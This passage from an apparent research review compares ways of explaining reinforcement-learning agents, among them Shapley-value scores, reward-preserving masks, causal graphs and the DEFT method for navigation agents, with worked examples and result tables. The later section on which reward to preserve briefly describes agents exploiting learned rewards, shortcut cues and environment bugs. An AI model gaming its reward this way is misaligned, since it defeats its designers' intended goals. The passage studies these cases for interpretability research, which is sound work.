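The first function involves an assumption that the agent's ordinary behaviour can't confirm. In the 2025 paper's example, a road sign gives a vehicle both a direction and a distance. At a junction where a wrong turn lowers the outcome by 10, the direction gets an outcome score of 5 if the vehicle can use nothing else, and 2.5 if it could use the distance equally well. Both kinds of vehicle follow the sign on every trip, so watching them would not show which score is right.

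SVERL uses the average above, which is the closest match to the original policy (in mean squared error) among all policies that see only $C$. Under this method, the distance counts as useful if it identifies the right turn, even if the vehicle's software never reads it. An alternative is to draw the hidden values independently of the visible ones. A feature that the policy ignores then always scores zero, but some of the resulting combinations of values may never occur. The paper favors the first method but acknowledges that the choice may be up to the user.

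### Examples in which the targets disagree

The simplest example is Gridworld-A, a grid with two columns and three rows, where the top row is the goal. Each move subtracts 1 from the return, and reaching the goal adds 10. The best move is always north, which gives a return of 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the middle row.

For a square in the bottom row, an observer who knows neither coordinate estimates the return as the average, 8.5. Learning $y$ lowers the estimate by 0.5, to 8. The change is the same if the observer already knows $x$, so $y$ gets a prediction score of −0.5. Its outcome score is 0, because the agent goes north whether or not it can see its position. Beechey and colleagues conclude that applying Shapley values to a value function doesn't explain an agent's performance, although earlier studies of power grids and traffic lights had used them for that purpose.

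Their Tic-Tac-Toe example shows the reverse. The agent plays X against an opponent that never makes a mistake, so the best it can do is draw. The opponent will complete a line and win unless the agent marks the bottom-centre square. The outcome scores are highest for the two squares that the opponent has marked, because those marks are the reason the agent needs to block. The prediction scores are zero for every square, because with correct play every position leads to a draw and nothing on the board helps predict the return.

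A feature's effect on behaviour can also differ from its effect on the outcome in less obvious places than a fork. In one square of another grid, Gridworld-C, the $x$ coordinate raises the probability of the best move, north, more than the $y$ coordinate does. Yet the two contribute equally to the return, because knowing $x$ also makes the agent more likely to choose east, the worst move. A heat map for "north" would not show the effect on east.

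The longest example, from *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, follows an agent through a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind. The secret code has two letters, each A or B, and the agent has three guesses. After each guess, the agent sees how many letters are correct and in the right position (the position clue) and how many are correct but misplaced. Each wrong guess gives a reward of −1. In this episode, the code is AB.

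1. The agent sees an empty board and guesses AA. The empty bottom row gets large positive scores for behaviour, because it tells the agent that this is the first guess. It gets large negative scores for prediction, because an agent that knows nothing yet can expect a low return. All the outcome scores are zero, since any first guess is equally good.
2. The position clue is 1, which leaves AB and BA, and the agent guesses BA. The clue gets large positive scores for behaviour and outcome, because it rules out codes. For prediction its score is negative. A clue of 0 would have left only one possible code, so a clue of 1 is bad news.
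3. The agent now knows the code and guesses AB. The previous guess and its clues score highly on all three targets. They determine the guess, the guess avoids another penalty, and an observer who sees them can predict that it will.

The position clue at the second guess is a good test of the view, because "this clue helped the agent" and "this clue lowered the expected return" sound contradictory but are both correct.

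One target can also help check a hypothesis about another. Beechey and colleagues examined an agent playing Minesweeper on a board of 16 squares with two hidden mines. In one position, the two unopened squares that hid mines had negative outcome scores, meaning that seeing them lowered the return. The researchers suspected that seeing an unopened square made the agent more likely to open it. They computed the behaviour scores for opening each square, and these were positive, as they should be if the hypothesis is correct.

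But the view that the two explanations answer different questions needs more than plausibility to support it, because it can sound reasonable even when one of the answers is wrong. The 2023 paper reported that a simulated taxi's $y$ coordinate contributed more to its return than its $x$ coordinate, and explained that knowing $y$ kept the taxi from trying to pick up passengers in the wrong place. The 2025 paper says that the two coordinates had accidentally been swapped, and in the corrected results $x$ contributes more for the same position. The 2023 explanation had sounded reasonable even though it was based on the swapped results.

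### The outcome scores add up to a step score

SVERL says nothing explicitly about critical steps, but a step score follows from its definitions. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the value with every feature visible and the value with none visible. If $N$ is the set of all features, the outcome scores $\phi_i$ of a state therefore satisfy

$$\sum_{i \in N} \phi_i = \tilde v_s(N) - \tilde v_s(\emptyset).$$

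The right-hand side is the return the agent loses if it acts in $s$ without seeing any of the state's features. It no longer refers to individual features. It measures how much the step mattered, using the agent's own average behaviour as the replacement. This follows from the definitions, but Beechey and colleagues do not report it. The outcome scores therefore automatically satisfy the consistency property, which requires the feature scores within a step to add up to the step's score.

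In the Mastermind episode, the agent makes eight guesses in all across the four possible codes: AA four times, BA twice, and AB and BB once each. If it can't see the board, it guesses in those proportions. Before the second guess, an agent that can see the board has an even chance of being right and expects to lose 0.5. An agent that can't see it has a 5/8 chance of wasting the turn on AA or BB, which loses 1 and leaves the same two codes possible. Its expected loss is 1.125, and the difference between the two losses, 0.625, is the sum of the outcome scores. The table gives the sums for all three targets, calculated the same way from the rules of the game.

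| Guess | Sum of behaviour scores | Sum of outcome scores | Sum of prediction scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, AA | 0.5 | 0 | −0.375 |
| Second, BA | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Third, AB | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.625 |

Only the outcome column ranks steps in the usual sense. It makes the last guess the most critical and the first guess irrelevant. The behaviour column measures how much more likely the guess is here than in the agent's play as a whole. Its total is high for an unusual action even if the action has no effect, and zero for an action the agent takes everywhere, however much the outcome depends on it. Someone who adds up the values in a heat map to find the critical steps may therefore be finding the unusual ones.

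Adding up the feature scores also hides cancellation between them. In Gridworld-B, which both papers use, the agent has to go east from one corner, state 1, and north from everywhere else. In state 2, next to that corner, the $x$ coordinate has an outcome score of about 0.33 and the $y$ coordinate about −0.17. The $y$ score is negative because knowing only $y$ makes the agent more likely to go east by mistake. The total, about 0.17, doesn't show that one feature helps and the other misleads.

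SVERL hides the features at every visit to a state, while a value gap changes the action only once. In state 1, an agent that can't see its coordinates goes north with probability 6/7, hits a wall, and stays in state 1, where its coordinates are still hidden. On average it wastes six moves before going east, so its return falls from 6 to 0. The outcome scores, 4 for $x$ and 2 for $y$, add up to this loss. If the coordinates were hidden for a single move, the agent would lose only 6/7 on average. The two calculations agree exactly only when the agent can't return to the same state, so SVERL can exaggerate the importance of states where an agent gets stuck.

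### The cost of dividing the credit

With $n$ features, exact Shapley values require $2^n$ combinations of visible and hidden features, and each combination requires an average over the states. Minesweeper has 16 features and about 175,000 states, which means 65,536 combinations. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* puts this at the limit of what is feasible. The step score alone takes much less computation because it needs only two combinations, one with every feature visible and one with every feature hidden. The others are needed to divide that score among the features.

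Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, replace the exact calculation with neural networks. For outcome scores, one network predicts how the agent would act with some features hidden, a second predicts the return that would follow, and a third estimates the Shapley values. In a small Mastermind game with eight features and 53 states, where exact answers are available for comparison, all three reached a mean squared error below 0.01. A network was less accurate when trained on another network's estimates than on exact values, so errors accumulate along the chain. For behaviour scores, they found they could omit the first network and train on sampled states instead, which halved the training time and avoided passing on that network's errors.

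They then tried games with 24 to 36 features, the largest with at least 280 billion states. Training settled after roughly the same number of updates in each, which suggests the method could be practical for larger problems. But nobody can compute the exact values for games of that size, so stable training doesn't show that the scores are accurate. These larger tests also covered only behaviour. The outcome scores, which would connect the features to the critical steps, are harder to approximate because they depend on everything that happens after the action.

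### The bridge scores zero

If the delivery robot knows its location and only the cue is hidden, the outcome scores add up to 0 at the fork, 0 on the bridge and 0.5 at the door. These are the same numbers as in the matched test, because the robot visits each place once. The two levels agree, and the bridge again doesn't count as critical.

The result depends on which features are hidden from the robot. SVERL's own step score hides all of them, including the location. Suppose that turning on the bridge is the same action as turning left at the fork. The robot drives straight in a third of its actions and turns left in a sixth, so if it didn't know where it was, it would turn on the bridge one time in three. The bridge would then score a third, and the credit would go to whatever gave the robot its location. If turning on the bridge were an action the robot never used anywhere, the score would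 be zero again. Whether the bridge counts as critical therefore depends on how someone labels the robot's actions, even though the labels don't change how dangerous the river is.

Rachum and colleagues point out that the 2023 version of SVERL measures how useful a feature is for making good decisions, so a feature can play a large part in how the environment works and still score zero. For example, the pests in the crop scenario from Wang, Meng and colleagues would score zero, because hiding them doesn't change how the policy waters the crop.

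A defender of the view can reply that a different target covers this, but that works only for the pests, not for the bridge. An observer who sees the pests will expect a smaller harvest, so the prediction scores reflect them. On the bridge, the robot always delivers its package, so its expected return is 1 at all three places and every prediction score is zero, as in Tic-Tac-Toe. The behaviour scores are also zero when the location is known and only the railings are hidden. The bridge therefore doesn't come out as important under any of the three targets.

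The missing question is "why does it matter what the robot does here?" The quantity to explain would be the gap between the value of the robot's action and the value of the alternative. The 2025 paper notes that its method for predictions could be extended to action values, and the gap is the difference between two action values. The gap is 0 at the fork, 1 on the bridge and 1 at the door. An observer who knows nothing about the robot's situation would estimate the gap as the average, 2/3. Learning that the robot is on a bridge raises the estimate to 1, and the method would divide the increase of 1/3 among the features that reveal the bridge, such as the location and the railings. For NavGPT, the same calculation would identify the parts of the scene that show that choosing the wrong direction at step 5 would be much worse than choosing the right one. A heat map explaining the gap could be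 compared directly with a value gap, and if the two still conflicted, a difference in questions could not be the reason.

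## The view that inputs should be judged by their effect on reward

Some researchers argue that a heat map like the delivery robot's, which highlights the sign at the fork, explains the wrong thing. Because an agent learns to collect reward, they think a feature-level explanation should show which inputs it needs to do so. The heat map would then explain the same thing as a ranking of steps. Other researchers still explain actions, but they look at how earlier inputs affect later actions. Both approaches depart from the usual practice, since Saulières classes heat maps among the methods that explain single actions.

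### The argument against matching actions

*Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) criticises what it calls action matching, which looks for the parts of the input that keep the agent's action the same. The paper argues that this explains a neural network and not a reinforcement-learning agent. An image classifier learns to reproduce correct labels, so it makes sense to preserve its output. A reinforcement-learning agent is not given the correct actions but learns whatever brings reward, and several actions may do equally well.

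Yang and colleagues give the example of a car that has to avoid an oncoming vehicle. Moving left by 0.12 or by 0.15 avoids the collision and earns the same reward, so an explanation that has to reproduce 0.12 exactly may include details that affect only the last few hundredths. In their other example, an agent in one game moves right to catch a ball, while an agent in a different game moves right to dodge one. They say that action matching would give both the same explanation. This example is weaker because the two agents would be different networks, and hiding a ball could affect them differently even if they act alike when they see the whole picture.

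### A second agent that preserves the reward

Yang and colleagues freeze the agent they want to explain and train a second one to draw a mask over each picture. The mask $m$ gives every pixel a weight between 0 and 1, and multiplying the picture by the mask dims the pixels with low weights. The frozen agent chooses an action $\tilde a$ from the dimmed picture, and the environment returns a reward. The second agent tries to maximise

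$$J = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[D\big(R(s,a),\, R(s,\tilde a)\big)\big] - \alpha \lVert m \rVert_1,$$

where $a$ is the action the frozen agent chooses from the full picture and $D$ is the distance between the two rewards. The last term penalises large masks. Without it, a mask that kept every pixel would be perfect and useless. When Yang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0 in the game AirRaid, the mask highlighted almost the whole screen.

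Supervised training would require information about how a small change in the action changes the reward, which the environment doesn't provide. The mask is therefore trained with reinforcement learning, which doesn't require this information. Each training episode lasts one step, so both actions start from the same state. StateMask has a similar objective, but it randomises actions instead of dimming pixels.

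The clearest results come from Duckietown, a driving simulator that rewards speed and keeping to the right side of the lane and penalises obstacles and grass. An action-matching method highlighted the left white line, the middle yellow line and the right white line. The reward-matching mask highlighted only the right white line, except when the left one was the only line in view. Yang and colleagues then removed the lines one at a time and ran the agent with 100 random seeds. It drove about as well without the yellow line, slightly worse without the left line and much worse without the right one. They also used reinforcement learning to train a mask to match actions, and that mask highlighted the yellow line too, so the difference came from the target rather than the training method.

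Yang and colleagues call the agent's attention to the yellow line "redundant" and "fake". It is redundant for the reward, but their own measurements suggest that it isn't fake. The actions chosen from masked pictures matched the original actions less closely when they removed the yellow line, and more closely when they added two more. They suggest that the line helps the agent locate itself and so repeat the same steering.

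They also retrained the agent on roads without a yellow line and found that action matching still highlighted a yellow line. They take this as proof that the method picks out irrelevant features, but a network can react to something it never saw in training. They concede that the features found by action matching help people predict what the agent will do.

### How far ahead the reward reaches

The main experiments match only the reward from the next step. In Pong, an average game lasted 1,634 steps, and only about 22 of them brought a nonzero reward. In most of the other frames, the agent would get zero whatever the mask hid, so the objective favours a blank mask. The share of steps with a reward was also below 5 per cent in Breakout and Space Invaders. Yang and colleagues see these games as evidence that their method can handle rare rewards, and in Breakout the masks did highlight the ball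 and the paddle. But the same network produces the masks for every frame, so it may be carrying over a pattern from the few frames with a reward. If so, the highlights in the other frames are extrapolated and may not show what affects the reward there.

Their longer version compares the rewards over $K$ steps. The agent acts once on the masked picture and sees everything again afterwards. If $K$ reaches the end of the episode and the environment involves no chance, the gap between the two returns is

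$$\big|Q^{\pi}(s,a) - Q^{\pi}(s,\tilde a)\big|.$$

The matched test measured this loss for the delivery robot, and SVERL's outcome scores divide a similar loss among the features. The longer version is therefore much closer than the one-step version to what a ranking of steps measures. Yang and colleagues tried it with $K = 10$ in Duckietown, where the mask highlighted the same lines further ahead, but they show this only in pictures.

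Two papers from 2025 use related scores partly to improve training. *Policy-Guided Causal State Representation for Offline Reinforcement Learning Recommendation*, a paper on recommender systems, alters parts of the state and compares the rewards before and after. It treats those parts as irrelevant if the distribution of rewards barely changes. In *VRAIL*, Kim, Jang and Han fit a simple model that estimates the state value from the features, and use it to reshape the reward. For a simulated taxi, the model identified having a passenger on board as an important subgoal.

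### Scoring earlier frames

A method from 2021 keeps the action as its target and extends the explanation over time. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call it TSCI. They start from Granger causality, the idea that a cause helps to predict its effects. A feature would count as a cause if hiding it moved the agent's actions further from the best ones. Nobody knows the best actions, but the triangle inequality gives a limit, because hiding a feature can't increase the error by more than it moves the action. They therefore train a mask to make this sum as small as possible over an episode, again with a penalty for large masks:

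$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t \Big( \mathcal{L}\big(\pi(\tilde s_t), \pi(s_t)\big) + \alpha \lVert v(\tilde s_t) - v(s_t) \rVert \Big).$$

Here $\tilde s_t$ is the masked state, $\mathcal{L}$ is the distance between the two actions, and $v$ is the agent's estimate of the state value. The value term is optional.

If the agent has no memory, summing over an episode only gives different weights to single-step errors, because each term depends on one state. A recurrent agent carries information from step to step, so a mask at one step can also affect later actions. The more important change is that every state contains the last four frames, and the mask scores all of them.

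In the driving game Enduro, the mask highlighted the other cars in the last two frames. Two views of a car show its direction and speed, which a heat map of the newest frame alone would miss. Shi, Huang and colleagues then hid information in different frames and measured the agent's return. The return changed little when they hid information in any one of the three older frames, fell more when they hid it in the newest frame, and nearly collapsed when they hid it in the last three. They also trained new masks under these conditions, and the highlighting shifted to older frames when a recent one was damaged. The frames can partly replace each other, so removing them one at a time makes the older ones look less important than they are.

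TSCI could detect the traffic light the delivery robot remembered if the light was still in one of the four frames. For longer gaps, the 2025 paper *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range* uses gradients to measure how far back an agent's inputs influence it. This gives a single number for the agent's use of its history but doesn't identify the cue it remembered.

TSCI shares three authors with the later reward-matching paper. Both papers measured the average return of a policy that received only the pixels each method had selected. Their figures for the blur and gradient methods are almost identical, so the results are probably comparable.

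| Game | Reward matching | TSCI | Single-step action matching | Blur | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2,802 | 2,903 | 2,755 | 1,741 | 820 |
| Seaquest | 2,561 | 2,517 | 2,357 | 1,830 | 836 |
| Space Invaders | 738 | not reported | 740 | 563 | 298 |

Reward matching has no clear advantage here, which is unsurprising because a mask that preserves every action also preserves the reward. Reward matching can show that a mask left out something the agent needed, but it can't show that it included too much, which is the fault Yang and colleagues attribute to action matching.

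### Direct and total effects

Inputs can also affect later actions by changing the environment. Wang, Meng and colleagues trace these effects with a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. In their irrigation example, a policy sets the amount of water from the humidity, the crop's weight and the solar radiation. Humidity affects the water directly because the policy reads it. It also affects the crop's weight, which the policy reads as well. For a small change in humidity $H$, the total effect on the water $I$ is

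$$\frac{dI}{dH} = \frac{\partial I}{\partial H} + \frac{\partial I}{\partial C}\,\frac{dC}{dH},$$

where $C$ is the crop's weight. The first term on the right is the direct effect, and the second is the effect through the crop. Suppose one more unit of humidity directly adds 0.2 units of water and raises the crop's weight by 0.5, and each unit of weight adds 0.6 units of water. The total effect is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. A heat map that changed only the humidity reading would report 0.2. If the direct effect were −0.3, the total would be zero, even though the policy used the humidity reading every day.

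To calculate the total effect, Wang, Meng and colleagues first learn from recorded episodes how each variable depends on those with arrows into it. They then work out what chance contributed that day, hold that contribution fixed, change the humidity and recalculate everything that depends on it. In their simulation, humidity scored higher than it did on a heat map. Rainfall also received a score, although it is not an input to the policy. The same calculation can estimate how today's humidity affects tomorrow's water.

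Whether the causal method is an improvement depends on what someone wants to know. In the simulation, a car decides when to brake from its distance to the end of the road. A heat map gives no weight to the car's distance from the start, while the causal method gives both distances equal weight because one determines the other. Equal weighting is a reasonable account of the physical situation, but an engineer looking for a faulty sensor would be better off with the direct effect, which identifies the reading the policy uses.

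The 2022 method needs the graph in advance, but *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) learns it from recorded episodes. For each pair of features, it estimates how one affects the change in the other while controlling for the rest, and draws an arrow if the 95 per cent interval for the effect excludes zero. Experts still have to choose the features, such as the number of units of each type in a strategy game, and the method assumes that these include every relevant variable. The arrows connect features to one another, so they describe the agent's strategy more than any single action.

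*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) applies a similar idea to steps. It separates the effect an action has through agents' later actions from the effect it has through the environment. If the delivery robot turned on the bridge, the loss would come through the environment, because no later action could save the package.

### Hiding regions from robots

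Recent robot experiments show that judging a heat map by the robot's actions can lead to a different conclusion than judging it by the results. *GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) studied a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. It compared its own heat maps with those of AGVP, which uses the model's attention weights, the values that control how much the model draws on each part of the input. In one test, the researchers hid the highest-ranked regions and measured how far the planned movement changed, while the robot kept following its original plan. In another, the robot acted on the altered images, and they counted how often it completed the task.

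On Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks, AGVP did slightly better in the first test, where hiding the top-ranked 40 per cent of the image changed the planned movement by 19.0 with AGVP's ranking and 18.1 with GRAF-VLA's. GRAF-VLA did better when the robot acted on the partly hidden images. Hiding the top-ranked 30 per cent cut the success rate to 6.6 per cent with GRAF-VLA's ranking, compared with 17.0 per cent for the better version of AGVP and 49.2 per cent for random regions. The regions that most changed the planned movement therefore differed from those the robot most needed to complete the tasks.

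Agrawal and colleagues tuned GRAF-VLA's settings on success rates but left AGVP's at their published values, which may explain part of the reversal. The reversal also didn't recur on LIBERO, another set of tasks, where AGVP did better on both measures when the team hid small parts of the image. Neither method uses the reward to draw its maps, so researchers can test a heat map by results without training a new mask.

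Judging inputs by their effect on reward can describe the agent as well as the task, because the inputs that matter for success differ between agents. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of this by hiding chosen objects from several robot models and recording the fall in success. For π0.5, hiding the target object had the largest effect, lowering success by 76 percentage points. For OpenVLA, hiding the robot's own body lowered success by 69 points, and hiding the target object lowered it by 48.

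### Actions that made no difference

For the delivery robot, a mask that preserved the whole return would keep the light at the door and be blank at the fork and on the bridge. It would agree with the ranking of steps at the fork, but only because it left out the sign, so it wouldn't explain why the robot turned left. That matters if the turn has a drawback that the reward doesn't include, such as driving past a school.

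A small mask can also leave out one of two cues that the agent could use interchangeably. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a 2024 paper on Pong and other games, found that agents can learn to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, because the opponent always follows the ball. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, a 2025 paper on such shortcuts, shows an agent that reached the maximum score this way. If an agent relied only on the paddle, a reward-preserving mask would keep the paddle and expose the shortcut. If the agent could use either cue, the penalty on size would tend to leave just one in the mask, which might then show only the ball.

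### Which reward to preserve

The explanation can also depend on which reward the method uses. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, a 2025 paper on learned rewards, describes an agent that played Montezuma's Revenge with a reward function learned from data. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, but the learned function also rewarded it for reaching the top rung, so it stayed there indefinitely. A mask that preserved the learned reward would probably highlight the ladder. A mask that preserved the game's own score could be blank, because the agent earned no points by standing there. The learned reward is the better choice for explaining why the agent stayed on the ladder.

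*AI Finds A Way*, a 2026 paper on unintended solutions, distinguishes reward functions that encourage the wrong behaviour from environments with bugs that let an agent bypass the challenge. In either case, a reward-preserving mask could highlight what the agent exploited. But this would appear as what the agent needs to perform well, and only someone who knew the intended goal would recognise the problem.

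A total reward can also combine several aims. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper on splitting rewards, presents a method that learns separate masks for the parts of the reward. In the game Gopher, the method traced an agent's choice between two moves to the part of the reward that concerns the gopher.

NavGPT doesn't come with a reward, so an engineer would have to choose one, as DEFT's step scores also require. Suppose the reward is 1 for reaching the destination and 0 otherwise. The run with the staircase failed, so its return was 0. With the staircase or the whole scene hidden, the agent would probably still fail, and the return would stay at 0. The best mask would then keep none of the input, even though the agent went wrong at the staircase. For a failed run, it would make more sense to find the smallest change to the input that raises the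 return, much as *CausalFlow* does with steps.

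## The view that one model should produce both explanations

A reward-preserving mask brings a heat map closer to a ranking of steps by changing what the heat map explains. Wang and colleagues instead keep explaining the agent's action, the usual target, and argue that computing both explanations from one network closes the alignment gap. In their method, DEFT, one output (or head) of the network produces the heat map and another ranks the steps, and both use the same internal representation of the scene.

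A reasonable argument for using one model is that two explainers trained separately may learn to recognise different things. If the step-ranking explainer has never learned to tell stairs from a ramp, it can't mark a step as critical because of the stairs, even if the other explainer's heat map highlights them strongly. Two heads on one network at least start from the same information.

### How DEFT works

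DEFT explains agents for vision-and-language navigation, in which an agent follows written directions through a building using what it sees. In the version studied here, the building is a network of fixed viewpoints, and at each step the agent looks around and either moves to a neighbouring viewpoint or stops.

Each of the surrogates that Wang and colleagues train has a backbone, which turns the directions, the current view and a memory of earlier steps into a list of numbers $h_t$. In simplified notation,

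$$h_t = B(I, O_t, h_{t-1}), \qquad \hat\pi_t = A(h_t), \qquad m_t = M(h_t),$$

where $I$ is the directions, $O_t$ the view at step $t$ and $B$ the backbone. The Action Head $A$ gives a probability for each possible move, and the Mask Head $M$ gives a score for how much the step matters.

In the first of two training stages, Wang and colleagues train the backbone and the Action Head together to reproduce the agent's choices, combining an imitation loss with a reinforcement-learning loss. The surrogate also has a critic, which estimates values. They train four surrogates for each agent because agents such as NavGPT are unstable and a single surrogate may have biases of its own.

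To draw the heat map, they apply integrated gradients to the action probability of each surrogate and average the results:

$$\text{EIG}_i(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{IG}^{(k)}_i(x), \qquad K = 4.$$

A region that influences only one of the four surrogates keeps a quarter of its attribution, while a region that influences all four equally keeps all of it.

In the second stage, they freeze the backbone and train only the Mask Head, which works like StateMask's mask network but substitutes random viewpoints for the agent's choices. Its training uses a reward with three parts:

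$$r = r_{\text{stop}} + r_{\text{prog}} + r_{\text{fid}}.$$

The first rewards stopping in the right place and penalises failure. The second rewards getting closer to the goal, measured as walking distance. The third compares the agent's path $P$ with the reference path $R$ for the directions, using

$$\text{nDTW}(P,R) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\text{DTW}(P,R)}{|R|\, d}\right).$$

Here DTW is the total distance between the two paths after matching their points in order as closely as possible, $|R|$ is the length of the reference path, and $d$ is a distance threshold. The score is 1 for identical paths and falls towards 0 as they diverge. A step can therefore count as critical because it takes the agent off the prescribed route, even if the agent still reaches the goal.

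### Results for the ranking of steps

The tests used 216 trajectories from Room-to-Room, a collection of written directions through scanned buildings, and three agents: NavGPT; MapGPT, which also gives its language model a map; and NavGPT-2, an open-source agent that behaves almost identically on every run. Two scores measure the quality of a ranking. The relative reward difference (RRD), which comes from AIRS, compares the effect of changing the top-ranked steps with the effect of changing random ones:

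$$\text{RRD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\big|R^{(i)}_{\text{mask}} - R^{(i)}_{\text{org}}\big|}{\big|R^{(i)}_{\text{rand}} - R^{(i)}_{\text{org}}\big|}.$$

$R_{\text{org}}$ is the original total reward, and the other two are the totals after changing the top-ranked steps and random steps. A value above 1 means that the ranking does better than chance. The second score, from EDGE, is called Fidelity:

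$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(\log p_d^{(i)} - \log p_l^{(i)}\big),$$

where $p_d$ is the normalised drop in reward and $p_l$ is the longest unbroken run of top-ranked steps, as a fraction of the journey. The second term penalises a method for choosing steps that are next to each other.

Wang and colleagues compared DEFT with plain StateMask, a value gap calculated with the surrogate's critic, and a gradient method that uses the log probability of the chosen action. Higher values are better throughout the table.

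| Method | NavGPT, RRD | NavGPT, Fidelity | MapGPT, RRD | MapGPT, Fidelity | NavGPT-2, RRD | NavGPT-2, Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFT | 4.13 | 0.23 | 1.28 | 0.15 | 3.15 | 0.77 |
| Value gap | 3.97 | 0.13 | 1.16 | 0.04 | 3.26 | 0.66 |
| Gradient | 3.79 | −0.46 | 1.06 | −0.96 | 2.80 | −0.41 |
| StateMask | 3.65 | −0.45 | 1.01 | −0.24 | 2.48 | −0.40 |

DEFT scores best in five of the six columns. The exception is RRD on NavGPT-2, where the value gap scores 3.26 and DEFT 3.15. The value gap is close behind in the other five columns, although it needs no Mask Head. The scores are averages of three runs, with no measure of spread, so it is hard to tell how much the smaller differences mean.

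Wang and colleagues interpret negative Fidelity scores as a significant mismatch between a ranking and the agent's performance, but the formula also depends on where the steps lie. Suppose a journey has six steps and changing the top two removes 0.3 of the reward. If those two are adjacent, the score is log(0.3) − log(2/6), or about −0.11. If they are apart, it is log(0.3) − log(1/6), or about 0.59. The difference of 0.69 is about as large as DEFT's lead over StateMask on NavGPT, so some of that lead could come from choosing steps that are further apart. Adjacent steps can also be the right answer, for example if an agent needs two moves to get past a confusing staircase.

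### Results for the heat maps

GPT-4 doesn't provide probabilities for its moves, so the heat-map tests check whether the agent repeats its original choice. For insertion, Wang and colleagues start from a blank picture and add the highest-ranked pixels. If the heat map is good, the agent should soon return to its original choice, so a higher score is better. For deletion, they blur the highest-ranked pixels, and a lower score is better. The third measure, µFidelity, hides random sets of pixels and correlates their total attribution with the change in the agent's behaviour.

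They compared DEFT with integrated gradients on one surrogate; Guided-IG, which adapts the integration path to avoid noise; SMDL, which searches for a small set of informative regions; and HSIC, a statistical method that queries the agent itself. HSIC was so slow that they ran it only on NavGPT-2. The table gives insertion and deletion scores for a quarter of the pixels.

| Agent | Measure | Integrated gradients | Guided-IG | SMDL | HSIC | DEFT |
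|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NavGPT | Insertion | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.69 | – | 0.75 |
| NavGPT | Deletion | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.72 | – | 0.76 |
| NavGPT | µFidelity | −0.101 | −0.029 | −0.010 | – | 0.013 |
| MapGPT | Insertion | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.69 | – | 0.70 |
| MapGPT | Deletion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 | – | 0.69 |
| MapGPT | µFidelity | 0.024 | 0.038 | 0.030 | – | 0.069 |
| NavGPT-2 | Insertion | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
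| NavGPT-2 | Deletion | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| NavGPT-2 | µFidelity | −0.006 | −0.008 | 0.000 | −0.006 | 0.001 |

DEFT has the highest insertion score for every agent, by 0.01. On deletion, SMDL beats it on NavGPT (0.72 to 0.76), and HSIC ties with it on NavGPT-2. DEFT's µFidelity correlations are always positive, as Wang and colleagues emphasise, but they range only from about 0.001 to 0.069 (the original table gives them in thousandths), so the heat maps predict almost none of the variation in how the agents respond to hidden pixels.

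The insertion and deletion scores are also surprisingly similar. NavGPT repeats its choice 75 per cent of the time with only the top quarter of the pixels, and 76 per cent of the time with that quarter blurred. The top quarter may contain about as much useful information as everything else, or many choices may depend mainly on the directions and the journey so far and would stay the same without almost any quarter of the pixels. Testing a random quarter would help distinguish these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one.

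Averaging four surrogates helps only a little. For NavGPT, going from one surrogate to four raises the insertion score from 0.74 to 0.75 and leaves deletion at 0.76. The gain is larger for MapGPT, from 0.67 to 0.70 on insertion and from 0.72 to 0.69 on deletion. For NavGPT-2, the reported deletion score for a single surrogate is 0.74 in the test of ensemble sizes but 0.80 in the main comparison, although both should be ordinary integrated gradients. If 0.74 is correct, one surrogate does slightly better on deletion than DEFT's four.

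### The choice of reward and the cost

Wang and colleagues also varied the reward with MapGPT. With the stop reward alone, DEFT's Fidelity was −0.74 and its RRD was 1.03, barely better than choosing steps at random. Adding the progress reward raised these to 0.08 and 1.22, adding the path reward instead raised them to −0.08 and 1.15, and using all three rewards raised them to 0.15 and 1.28. The stop reward comes only at the end of the journey, so it gives the Mask Head little information about which step was responsible.

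The stop reward is the closest match for anyone who mainly wants to know why a journey failed, but it gives the worst ranking. The full reward gives a better ranking, but partly for a different question, because it also covers progress and obedience to the prescribed route.

DEFT needs a moderate amount of computing. For MapGPT, each surrogate took 2.4 hours to train and the Mask Head took 1.14 hours, on one graphics card. After that, a heat map takes about 102 seconds, and scoring every step of a journey takes 3 seconds. HSIC would need more than 750 queries to MapGPT for each heat map, which Wang and colleagues estimate would take about 125 minutes and $3.73. They estimate that DEFT, including its training time, becomes faster than HSIC after five explanations. Recording the MapGPT runs that the surrogates imitate also requires calls to the language model.

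### What the two heads share

The heat map depends on the backbone and the Action Head, and Wang and colleagues finish training both before they start on the Mask Head. If they discarded the Mask Head or retrained it with another reward, the heat map would stay the same. The heat-map results above therefore measure the effect of averaging surrogates, and the ranking of steps did not contribute to them.

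The first stage could influence the Mask Head's output, because the Mask Head uses features that the backbone learned in that stage. But neither stage's training includes a term that compares the two heads' outputs. The first stage concerns the agent's choices, and the second concerns the reward. The two heads' scores also rely on different replacements, random viewpoints for one and a blank image for the other.

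The delivery robot's two explanations would therefore still disagree at the fork even if they came from a shared backbone. The Action Head would use the sign, while the Mask Head would need only the location.

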